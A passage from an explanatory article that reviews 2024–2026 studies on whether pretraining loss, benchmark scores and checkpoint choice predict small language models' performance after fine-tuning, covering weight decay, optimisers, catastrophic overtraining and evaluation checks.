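| Llama 2 design, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer who tuned weight decay by loss would move it in the right direction, well above the default of 0.1, but usually not far enough. The agreement at 4 billion parameters is weak evidence because the researchers tried only weight decays of 0, 0.1 and 1.0 at that size.

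The clearest conflict between loss and performance after fine-tuning is at 140 tokens per parameter. Models with weight decay of 0.1 (the default), 0.3 and 1.0 had losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064 respectively. After fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, the two models with higher weight decay were noticeably better than the default. This was true even though the model with weight decay of 1.0 had averaged only 56% on the common-sense and language tests before fine-tuning, compared with 61% for the default model.

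This longer training is closer to how developers train small models, but the evidence about it is the most limited. The group had only four models, one for each setting, and the default model came from an earlier project. The best weight decay could be different again at SmolLM3's ratio of about 3,700 tokens per parameter. Han and colleagues suggest that the best value may keep falling as training gets longer.

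Their main experiments also used fixed fine-tuning settings. Higher weight decay leaves a model with smaller weights, so a step of a given size changes them by a larger proportion, and a fixed learning rate could suit those models better. To check this for OLMo 2 1B at 20 tokens per parameter, the researchers tried 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and fine-tuning weight decay on two reasoning datasets. Higher pretraining weight decay still gave better results when each model used its best combination. The researchers did not repeat the check at 140 tokens per parameter.

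They propose three reasons why weight decay might help:

- **Clearer internal features.** A simple classifier could identify the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the internal signals of models with higher weight decay. Fine-tuning may then need only to refine features that already exist.
- **Simpler attention.** Attention is the part of a transformer that decides which earlier tokens matter for the current one. Weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the number of independent directions in the matrices that make this decision, which may stop the model from fitting quirks of its pretraining text.
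- **Less overfitting.** The gap between loss on the training text and loss on held-out text shrank as weight decay rose.

All three changes came with higher weight decay, but the experiments did not vary them separately and so don't show which one improved fine-tuning.

The safety task came closest to ordinary instruction tuning. Han and colleagues tuned the models on 20,000 general requests from Alpaca and up to 2,000 safety examples, but scored only the harmfulness of their responses to 100 malicious prompts. A model could do well on this measure by refusing everything. The study therefore supports choosing a higher weight decay for a model that will be fine-tuned for reasoning, but provides little evidence about general assistants.

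### A change of architecture

Models with different architectures can also differ in loss but score about the same on benchmarks. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 512 narrow layers and one with 128 wide layers. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss, but the two models' averages over 14 benchmarks were almost identical (52.2 for the wide model and 52.3 for the deep one). The wide model was better at predicting the last word of a story passage and choosing the likely continuation of a scene, both of which resemble next-token prediction. The deep model was better at school mathematics, scoring 38.1 to the wide model's 35.3.

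The deep model also trained at twice the wide model's peak learning rate. When Chen and Wei trained the deep design at the wide model's rate in another experiment, it averaged only 49.4. The mismatch between loss and scores may therefore be due as much to the learning rate as to the shape of the network.

Their second example concerns normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to keep them in a manageable range. Most current models normalise the input to each layer. Chen and Wei's proposed design, Keel, also adds the layer's output to a strengthened copy of its input and then normalises the sum. At the lowest of three learning rates, the standard design had a slightly lower training loss but averaged 49.5, while Keel averaged 50.5. A one-point difference between single runs is weak evidence. At the two higher rates, Keel's average was more than 3 points higher.

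These comparisons used training loss instead of validation loss, and they tested base models. Chen and Wei also fine-tuned one pair of models after a trillion tokens of pretraining, searching over learning rates and training lengths for each. Keel scored higher before and after fine-tuning. Chen and Wei do not report that the standard design had the lower loss in that pair, so the experiment can't show whether a mismatch between loss and scores would persist after fine-tuning. None of the benchmarks was designed to measure instruction following.

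### Muon, and evidence in favour of loss

All the pretraining runs by Yano, Han and Chen used AdamW, the usual optimiser, which scales the step for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, updates each matrix of weights as a unit, with about equal strength in every direction. It can reach a given loss with roughly half the computation, so developers need to know whether that advantage remains after tuning.

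Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, found that it did. They pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 24 or 193 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on Tülu 3 with either optimiser, choosing the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each combination. They averaged the scores over six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and over three fine-tuning seeds.

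| Pretraining tokens | Pretraining optimiser | Score after SFT with AdamW | Score after SFT with Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 billion | AdamW | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| 24 billion | Muon | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| 193 billion | AdamW | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| 193 billion | Muon | 24.7 | 27.6 |

In the 24-billion-token runs, models pretrained wholly or partly with Muon had a lower validation loss than the AdamW model and did better on average after SFT, so choosing by loss would have worked. With 193 billion tokens, Muon's lead after SFT grew to between 2.7 and 5.7 points, while the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.4. This effect is larger and better replicated than the gain from a constant learning rate, but only SFT was repeated with different seeds, and the tests again left out instruction following.

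*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found more mixed results. Before SFT, Muon did much better than AdamW on both pretraining text and the three tuning tasks. When each model was tuned with the same optimiser used to pretrain it, Muon kept a clear advantage on the general instructions in Alpaca, learning the new data with less forgetting, but was only about level with AdamW on mathematics and code. These results after tuning measure the balance of learning and forgetting, not the quality of responses.

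The choice of tuning optimiser can also affect which base model looks more plastic. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) pretrained two 561-million-parameter models, one with Muon and one with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, and adjusted the training so that their benchmark scores were similar. They then fine-tuned both models on Wikipedia articles with each optimiser, averaging the results over three seeds. With Adam, perplexity fell by 29% for the Adam-pretrained model and 26% for the Muon-pretrained one. With Muon, it fell by about 28% for both. Each model improved most with the optimiser used to pretrain it, even though they searched for the best tuning rate in every case.

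Zhao and colleagues found that switching optimisers between pretraining and SFT on a broad mixture of requests hardly lowered benchmark scores, though using the same optimiser for both did reduce forgetting. When they continued pretraining on the original kind of data, switching seemed harmful at a single fixed learning rate, but the harm disappeared once they tuned the rate for each combination of optimisers.

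## Earlier and later checkpoints of one training run

After choosing a model's size, data and optimiser, a developer still has to decide when to stop pretraining and which checkpoint to tune. Loss falls throughout almost all of a normal run, so choosing by loss nearly always means choosing the last checkpoint. For much of a run, the latest checkpoint does seem to be the best choice. For example, when Shen and colleagues tuned successive checkpoints of a mathematical model, the later ones solved more problems. But developers often train small models on thousands of tokens per parameter, and the evidence from that far into a run is less favourable to the last checkpoint.

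### OLMo-1B after 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens

Sun and Dredze, among others, were fine-tuning intermediate checkpoints in 2024. The best-known result comes from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which used six public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an older relative of OLMo 2 1B, saved after 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens. The researchers ran SFT on each checkpoint using only the preferred responses from Anthropic-HH, a set of about 180,000 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected response. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates, kept the one with the best AlpacaEval score, and averaged the results of three tuning runs.

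Before tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving on every benchmark up to the last checkpoint. After tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and 2% lower on ARC, a school science test. It scored about the same as the tuned 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so the second half of pretraining brought no gains that survived SFT. Tuning on Tülu, an early version of the Tülu 3 collection, also gave worse results when pretraining continued past about 2.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, where pretraining a model for too long makes it perform worse after later modification.

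The drop on AlpacaEval is direct evidence about instruction following. As in the experiments on constant learning rates, Llama 3 70B judged the model's responses against those of a model of the same kind, tuned on the same data.

The AlpacaEval difference is small, though. Springer and colleagues describe the test as having 20,000 instructions, but the standard version has 805. With 805 instructions and scores near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, treating the two sets of scores as independent. Averaging three tuning runs should narrow it somewhat. The decline is more convincing because scores on several other benchmarks fell at the same time.

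Choices made during SFT can matter as much as the last 700 billion tokens of pretraining did here. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 75 tuning runs and found a median accuracy gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints within a run. It also warns that the checkpoint with the best validation score may have scored highest partly by chance, so choosing it may not recover all 3.5 points.

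The decline also depended on the kind of tuning. When the researchers trained OLMo-1B checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on image tasks kept rising with more pretraining, but scores on some text benchmarks, such as PIQA (everyday physics), fell.

### Why growing sensitivity gives a U-shaped curve

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, not counting token embeddings, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. Training the 30-million-parameter model on 128 billion tokens works out to about 4,300 tokens per parameter, slightly more than for SmolLM3.

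They first tried the simplest modification, adding random noise to the trained weights. They scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's initial weights, so every model received the same amount however long it had trained. The same noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity.

Longer pretraining therefore has two opposite effects on the loss after noise. It lowers the loss that the model starts from, by less and less as training goes on, and it increases the damage that the noise does. These invented figures show how the two combine:

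| Training tokens | Loss before noise | Rise caused by noise | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.60 | 0.04 | 3.64 |
| 16 billion | 3.45 | 0.07 | 3.52 |
| 32 billion | 3.35 | 0.12 | 3.47 |
| 64 billion | 3.28 | 0.21 | 3.49 |
| 128 billion | 3.23 | 0.36 | 3.59 |

Going from 16 to 32 billion tokens lowers the loss before noise by 0.10 nats and increases the damage from noise by 0.05, so the loss after noise falls. Going from 32 to 64 billion lowers the loss before noise by only 0.07 and increases the damage by 0.09, so the loss after noise rises. Because the loss before noise (second column) falls throughout, a developer using it to choose a model would pick the last one, although the third has the lowest loss after noise.

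The turning point depends on the size of the modification. For small shifts in the weights, halving the noise cuts the damage to about a quarter. With half the noise, the noisy loss in the table would still be falling at 128 billion tokens. Springer and colleagues found that larger noise made the curve turn earlier in their models.

They also proved that the same thing happens in a much simpler model, a two-layer linear network. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength s lowers the loss by s². It also gives the noise one more pattern to disturb, at a cost of 2dγ²s, where d is the number of inputs and γ is the size of the noise. In the idealised case, the net change in the noisy loss is

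$$\Delta \tilde{L} = 2d\gamma^2 s - s^2$$

Learning a pattern therefore helps only if s exceeds 2dγ². With 100 inputs and noise of 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the noisy loss by 3, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. The model learns the strongest patterns first, so once a pattern is too weak to help, all later ones are too.

A second proof covers fine-tuning the linear network on a new task. If the new task differs enough from the original one and fine-tuning is not regularized, longer pretraining eventually makes the fine-tuned network worse at the original task. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights delays this decline, but the network then learns the new task less well. Real language models are far from linear, so these proofs mainly show that the explanation is coherent.

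Sensitivity to noise is closely related to flatness, but curvature at the pretrained weights captures only part of it. In the 30-million-parameter models, curvature predicted the effect of very small weight shifts well, but shifts as large as those in fine-tuning raised the loss much more than curvature predicted. This may be one reason flatness has not consistently predicted results after tuning.

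### How much depends on the tuning learning rate

Fine-tuning moves the weights in useful directions, so it may not affect a model as random noise does. Springer and colleagues therefore tuned the same small models on ten datasets for classification, question answering, mathematics and code. With a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning raised perplexity on web text more the longer a model had been pretrained, just as noise had. At high enough learning rates, perplexity on the new task also fell and then rose as pretraining continued.

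When the researchers chose a new learning rate for each checkpoint, as a sensible developer would, longer pretraining eventually hurt the new task on only two of the six datasets they discuss most, one for classifying questions and one for judging whether a sentence follows from another. Perplexity on web text got worse for four of the six. The remaining harm was therefore mostly a loss of general abilities. All of these results are perplexity measurements, and none of the ten datasets trains a model to follow open-ended instructions.

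The effect of longer pretraining depends on how quickly the best fine-tuning learning rate for the new task falls as pretraining continues. If it falls quickly, the lower rate makes up for the model's greater sensitivity, and both new-task performance and general abilities keep improving. If it falls slowly, new-task performance may improve while general abilities decline. If it doesn't fall, both may decline. A developer can always choose a rate lower than the best one for the new task, which protects general abilities, but the model then learns the task less well.

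Rofin and colleagues confirmed that the learning rate used in tuning matters. They tuned four one-billion-parameter models (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and Hubble) on Anthropic-HH at several learning rates, and compared copies of each model once they reached the same tuning loss. The copies tuned at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability. The copies had learned the tuning data equally well, as measured by loss, so learning more doesn't explain the extra forgetting.

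In their explanation, doubling the length of a step about doubles how far the model's internal signals drift from those of the base model, but it less than doubles the drop in tuning loss. Reaching a given tuning loss in a few long steps therefore causes more drift than reaching it in many short ones. Lower learning rates shorten the steps and so take more computation, but this is rarely a serious obstacle for a model with only a billion parameters.

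Tuning every checkpoint at the same high learning rate would therefore make the later ones look bad. Springer and colleagues avoided this in their main comparison, but they chose each checkpoint's rate by its AlpacaEval score. The rate that gives the best chat responses may still be too high to preserve general knowledge.

### Model size and the decaying learning rate

The OLMo-1B result may not apply to larger models. In the same study, 7-billion-parameter OLMo models showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, though they may not have trained for long enough. Three trillion tokens is about 430 per parameter for a model of that size, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If the turning point depends on tokens per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at around 17 trillion tokens. The study does not show that it depends on this ratio, but if it does, small models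 are the most likely to reach it.

The other complication is that the learning rate was falling during the pretraining run that produced all the OLMo-1B checkpoints, so later checkpoints had trained on more tokens and ended at a lower rate. Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to this decay. In the runs they followed, sensitivity grew as the rate fell.

Experiments on the smaller controlled models partly address this objection. Springer and colleagues gave each model its own schedule ending at a learning rate of zero, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. But a longer schedule also spends more steps at low rates, so the experiment does not completely separate the effect of more text from the effect of more time at a low rate. If the number of tokens causes the harm, a developer would have to stop earlier and accept a higher loss, whereas harm caused by decay could be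 addressed by changing the schedule while continuing to train on new text.

Earlier experiments by Liu and colleagues seem to show the opposite, since continuing to train after the loss levelled off moved their models to flatter regions of the loss landscape and made them more accurate. Springer and colleagues reply that pretraining on web text rarely continues until the loss stops falling, so the two findings apply to different situations.

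### Results from OLMo 2 and other models

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, tuned them on Anthropic-HH, and compared their responses on AlpacaEval. The tuned late checkpoints won nearly 50% of their comparisons with the tuned final checkpoint.

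This result, near 50%, does not replicate the decline, because an overtrained final checkpoint should have lost more often than it won. It also gives little support for choosing checkpoints by loss, since the last stretch of pretraining lowered the loss but made no difference to the responses that the judge could detect.

Other results in the study do fit the idea of growing sensitivity. With longer pretraining, the tuned models' loss kept falling on held-out Anthropic-HH text but stopped improving or rose on instructions from Alpaca Farm. Li and colleagues then tuned each checkpoint separately on the two datasets and compared the two versions head to head on AlpacaEval. The Anthropic-HH version won 14% of the time at an earlier checkpoint and 9% at a later one. They conclude that overtrained models pick up more peculiarities of their tuning data. The lower win rate could also mean that the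 Alpaca Farm version had improved faster, since each version was measured only against the other.

The study's main subject is a possible alternative to loss called the effective rank. It measures how many independent directions a model's internal signals use:

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the signals' variation that lies along direction $i$. If the variation is spread equally over four directions, the effective rank is 4. If 97% lies along one direction and 1% along each of the other three, the effective rank is about 1.2.

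During pretraining, the effective rank first collapsed, then grew, then shrank again, while the loss fell almost steadily. The Pythia models memorised short phrases while the rank was growing, and most of their improvement on trivia questions came later, while it was falling. Li and colleagues therefore show that a falling loss can accompany quite different changes inside the model. These are correlations, and the study does not show that a developer who picked checkpoints by effective rank would get better assistants.

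*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides some independent support for the idea that sensitivity grows with longer pretraining. It examines whether a small disturbance during fine-tuning leads a model to a substantially different solution. Longer pretraining could make the outcome less stable, both in OLMo checkpoints tuned on school mathematics problems and in MultiBERT, a set of models trained to fill in missing words. These results are evidence only about stability, because a less stable model may reach a different solution that is just as good.

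### Solution density

Random changes to the weights usually do some harm, but a few of them help with a particular task. The solution density is the share of random changes around a pretrained model that improve its score on the task:

$$\delta = P\big[\,s(\theta+\epsilon) > s(\theta)\,\big]$$

where θ stands for the pretrained weights, ε for a random change of a chosen size, and s for the task score. If δ is 1%, a developer who tries 100 random changes has a 63% chance of finding at least one improvement. If δ is 0.1%, the chance is below 10%.

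Sensitivity is the average damage that random changes to a model's weights do to its general ability, and density is how often such a change helps with one task. A model could be quite sensitive and still have many nearby weight settings that do better on that task. Density may be more relevant to tuning, because tuning searches for helpful changes.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) made 1,000 random changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and tested the results on reasoning tasks such as school mathematics. Helpful changes were more common for the larger, better models. For current large models, they were common enough that making random changes and keeping the best ones worked as a form of post-training. Most of the helpful changes improved some tasks and harmed others.

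Because small models have fewer good solutions close to their pretrained weights, their results after tuning may depend more on the particular checkpoint, the learning rate and the tuning data. The density of these solutions rises with model size, which agrees with the general pattern that larger models with lower loss do better after tuning. However, *Neural Thickets* compares models of different sizes, so it can't show whether density falls late in a single run. It also measures reasoning scores rather than instruction following.

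### Abrupt changes between neighbouring checkpoints

Catastrophic overtraining is a gradual decline, but in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found sudden changes in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, both above the small-model range. They gave the models prompts in which a simple pattern suggests one answer and the task requires another. In one test, the prompt contains solved arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. Continuing the pattern gives 4, but the correct answer is 8.

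The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its loss and its scores on ordinary benchmarks showed no comparable swing. Similar swings appeared in tests of common misconceptions, trick questions, and sentiment classification with the labels reversed in the prompt's examples. The last test resembles the conflicting instructions that Farajidizaji and Raina used, but the model had to infer the reversal from the examples.

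The researchers ruled out several simple explanations for the swings. One more training step hardly changed the model's behaviour, even at a high learning rate, so the swings do not come from step-to-step fluctuations in the weights. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. The researchers suggest that general methods and shallow habits compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which of them prevails.

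These differences could matter after tuning. The researchers used their tests to pick one checkpoint that did consistently well, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did consistently badly, at 4.9 trillion. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general tuning with some safety examples, the earlier one resisted 53% of attacks that supply the first words of a harmful reply for the model to continue, compared with 21% for the later one. The earlier checkpoint also did better on both measures than the final checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training, but choosing by loss would almost certainly have missed it.

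This comparison covers a few checkpoints from one model family, and neither outcome tests instruction following. Small models may not show the same swings. Wen and colleagues found that on some tests the 7-billion-parameter model kept following the shallow pattern throughout pretraining. For example, when every worked example in a letter-counting prompt had the same answer, the model kept repeating that answer and scored close to zero. A smaller model might swing on easier tasks, or it might never leave the shallow pattern, in which case there would be no better checkpoint to find.

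### Checkpoints that look equal until later training

A developer who distrusts loss can fine-tune several checkpoints and compare their IFEval scores. This tests instruction following more directly, but only at one stage of training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) found that checkpoints with almost equal scores after SFT could respond very differently to the next training stage.

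Six branches of OLMo 2 1B started from the same checkpoint at 49 billion tokens. Each trained on another 500 million tokens from one source: general web text, differently filtered web text, writing about values and the behaviour of AI models, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of them. After the same SFT, all six branches scored within about one point of each other on IFEval, refusal of harmful requests and general ability.

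The researchers next applied the same preference training to every branch. It rewarded helpful responses and, as a side effect, made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train two of the branches on a task unrelated to safety, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

| Later training | Refusal lost, web-text branch | Refusal lost, safety-text branch |
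|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning on arithmetic | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |

Both branches reached about 59% accuracy on the arithmetic, so the difference in refusals does not mean that one had simply learned less. The order of the text also mattered. Two branches were trained on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. In preference training, the branch trained on the safety text last lost an average of 21 points, and the branch trained on it first lost an average of 36.

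The safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests, which is a failure to follow instructions, and was about 0.9 points worse on general ability, so it was not a better assistant overall. The experiment measured changes in refusal, and does not show that instruction-following scores would diverge in the same way.

The effect was also smaller in models that had trained for longer. The same 500 million tokens reduced the loss of refusals by 9.1 points when added at 49 billion tokens, by 3.0 at 504 billion and by about 0.5 at 4 trillion. At 504 billion, the standard deviation across seeds was 4.5 points, so even the 3.0-point reduction may be noise. The effect seems to depend on the size of the final portion relative to all earlier training. At 49 billion tokens, the added portion was about 1% of the earlier training. SmolLM3's mid-training was about 1.2% of its pretraining, so a final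 stage of that relative size is realistic, but Lu and colleagues did not test one that large on a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

### Protecting abilities before tuning begins

Some of this loss may be preventable during pretraining. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) propose mixing some of the data intended for post-training into pretraining. They trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages: general web text, then a target dataset, then a different dataset that might make the model forget the target. One target dataset was text about music, and the other was FLAN, a collection of instructions for many tasks.

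In one experiment, early exposure to the music data barely changed the loss on it immediately after post-training. But after further tuning on chemistry text, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less of the music data, a difference that a developer comparing the models right after post-training would have missed.

Some of this benefit could come from the model seeing the target data more often in total. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a fixed number of music tokens, divided between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of them into pretraining raised the music loss immediately after post-training but lowered it after the chemistry stage. Replaying some of the earlier text or using dropout during post-training reduced forgetting further.

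All these results, including those for FLAN, are losses, so they do not show whether the models followed instructions better. They also concern a third stage of training that many assistants never go through. Early exposure would be of little use to a company that tunes a small model once and puts it on a phone, but it might help more if the company releases the model for customers to fine-tune.

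Training the model towards a flatter minimum of the loss is another possible remedy. Watts and colleagues mid-trained OLMo 2 1B with sharpness-aware minimisation, and the model then forgot 31% less when they tuned it on mathematics problems. Developers may therefore be able to make an overtrained checkpoint easier to tune without going back to an earlier one.

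## What model builders check besides pretraining loss

A builder who doesn't want to rely on pretraining loss can tune every candidate and test how well it follows instructions. This takes little compute for small models. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 384 H100 graphics processors for 24 days, or about 221,000 GPU-hours. That is 6.6 GPU-hours per billion tokens for each billion parameters. At that rate, tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take one processor roughly 40 minutes. Large models need much more compute. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, trying four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning used 256 processors per rate for 36 hours, almost 37,000 GPU-hours in all.

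Several cheaper checks can narrow the field first.

### Loss on several kinds of text

The check that takes the least compute is to measure loss separately on each kind of held-out text. *OLMoE* (2024), for example, plots a model's losses on books, Reddit posts and code throughout training.

Measuring loss separately on each type of text can show differences that an average hides. If model X has losses of 2.80 on books, 3.10 on forum posts and 1.20 on code, and model Y has 2.86, 3.00 and 1.24, both average 2.37 nats. But Y is better at predicting forum posts, which probably resemble users' requests more than books or code do. Separate losses can also show that a model's average is high only because some of the text is unfamiliar, as happened with Thomas's FineWeb-Edu models.

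Even forum posts contain few tokens that depend on following a request, so this check shares the main weakness of the overall average. With ten kinds of text to compare, a developer can also usually find one that favours the model they already liked, unless they decide beforehand which kinds matter.

### Loss on good responses

Loss on held-out requests paired with good responses is a more relevant measure. The evaluator gives the model each request and averages the loss over only the response tokens, so how well the model predicts the requests themselves doesn't affect the result.

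In its small experiments, which went up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the Olmo 3 team measured bits per byte on correct or human-written answers. It did so because models trained with so little compute often score no better than chance on mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests. Bhagia and colleagues' two-step method also starts from the loss on correct answers.

This works less well for open-ended requests, which have many good responses. If the reference response opens with "Great question!", a model that would have gone straight to the answer gets a higher loss, even though its own response may be better. The measure therefore depends partly on how closely the model's style matches the reference writer's.

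O'Neill and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, before tuning them on customers' data. For each of four customer tasks, they measured the models' loss on 200 reference responses and had GPT-5.5 grade the models' responses to the same requests. One task was graded on instruction following. Within each family, lower loss was associated with better grades on every task. Across both families, the rank correlation between loss and grades was only −0.35, because on some tasks Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of the same size but got worse grades.

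The results within model families mostly compare models of different sizes, so they don't show that response loss can distinguish between candidates of the same size. Comparing a model's loss on a good response with its loss on a nearly identical bad one would remove much of the effect of style. Ruis and colleagues made this comparison with "yes" and "no" in their test of implied meaning.

### Prompting a base model like an assistant

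A developer can also give the base model requests and read its output, which depends heavily on the prompt's format. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when requests were in a chat template, because it could not interpret the template's special markers. The researchers switched to plain text that began "Answer the following question."

Comparing base models in chat format would favour a model that has already seen chat markers, like Qwen3.5-2B-Base, even if supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would soon remove the difference. Plain text with a few worked examples is fairer, but it tests both whether a model can follow a request and whether it can continue a pattern.

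Prompting is more useful for finding faults in the training data. *No Second Run* (2026) describes the development of 801-30B-A3B, a model that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. During two pilot runs, the developers monitored its replies to greetings and everyday questions. When asked for a dinner recommendation, the model wrote a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense. The developers traced this to a large batch of badly filtered synthetic questions. Another prompt produced something resembling a password for a web service, then the same configuration file over and over. This output came from uncleaned code.

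Validation loss could easily miss both faults, since a model can memorise repetitive text and still predict ordinary text well. But a base model's replies don't help much in ranking models that have no obvious faults, because SFT is meant to change how a model replies.

### Benchmark scores before tuning

Many teams make most of their decisions by training small models and comparing their benchmark scores. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on the development of SmolLM3, recommends testing that each change helps before adding it to a working recipe. These tests should be fast and should separate good changes from bad ones early in training. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the SmolLM3 team mainly used a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens. At SmolLM3's efficiency, one such experiment takes about 300 GPU-hours,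 or 1/750 of the final run.

According to the playbook, training on arXiv papers can make small models worse, even though the papers seem like ideal training data. This is probably because their style is so narrow. Loss measured on scientific text would likely still have improved.

Benchmark scores are noisy, so the Olmo 3 team added questions to some of the noisier benchmarks and dropped others. It also averaged scores over groups of similar benchmarks, grouping them largely by how similarly they ranked 70 existing models.

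A less noisy score is only useful if models keep roughly the same order after tuning. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, tested this with models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters. At each size, they pretrained a model on each of nine data mixtures, which combined one of three web collections with code and reference text in different proportions. They then ran SFT on every model with Tülu 2, an instruction collection, and calculated the Pearson correlation between scores before and after SFT on 20 benchmarks. These are some of the results:

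| Benchmark | 240M | 1B |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| WiC (whether a word keeps its meaning) | −0.07 | −0.43 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

A developer could rely on HellaSwag scores to preserve the ranking of the nine mixtures, but not on WinoGrande or WiC scores. The negative correlations aren't a reason to prefer the model with the lower score, because with only nine models, correlations as strong as those for WinoGrande and MNLI at 240 million parameters would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

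The high values may also be too optimistic for choosing between similar mixtures. The share of web text ranged from 25% to 65%, and mixtures that differ this much are easier to rank consistently than near-identical ones. Results at one model size also did not always hold at the other. Compared with a less filtered web collection, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on MNLI and similar tests by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion.

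Fan and colleagues scored the instruction-tuned models by which listed answer each model gave the highest probability. The correlations therefore show how well task accuracy carries over after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not whether it predicts instruction following.

### Base scores compared with tuned scores

*No Second Run* compares base and tuned scores within a single pretraining run. The developers tuned 23 checkpoints of 801-30B-A3B on the same data, using two epochs for the 13 earlier checkpoints and one for the 10 later ones. The rank correlation between the average benchmark score before tuning and the average score on a different set of tests after tuning was 0.80 for the earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for the later ones.

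Base scores also wrongly suggested that training had stalled. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the base average stayed near 61, but the tuned average rose from 65.3 to 66.8. The developers tuned each checkpoint only once, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise.

Taking the latest checkpoint would have worked better than using the benchmarks. The latest checkpoint had the best tuned score in both groups, and in the published figures the rank correlation between the amount of pretraining and the tuned score is 0.96 in each group. Loss normally falls as training continues, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would probably have worked well too. This result favours loss over benchmarks for choosing a checkpoint, at least in a run that shows no sign of catastrophic overtraining.

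The same developers also tuned their own base model and five from other companies on identical data, then tested all six on IFEval and IFBench. This is one of the few direct comparisons with instruction following.

| Base model | Benchmark average before tuning | IFEval after tuning | IFBench after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.7 | 89.3 | 64.9 |
| 801-30B-A3B | 73.1 | 85.5 | 63.3 |
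| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 73.1 | 86.7 | 58.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 68.5 | 87.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.2 | 86.7 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 55.7 | 69.0 | 45.2 |

Across the six models, the base average has a rank correlation of 0.94 with IFBench but only 0.49 with IFEval. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because four of the IFEval scores are within 2 points of each other and their order could be chance. The benchmarks clearly identified the weakest and strongest models but were less useful for ranking those in between. All six have far more total parameters than small models do, although they use only about 3 or 4 billion per token.

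How an evaluator presents a benchmark can also change the ranking. On HumanEval, a coding test, the prompting method that gave 801-30B-A3B its best score changed between checkpoints, so its developers took the highest score over all methods. This helps find abilities that one method misses, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so every candidate should get the same number of attempts.

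### A short fine-tune followed by an instruction test

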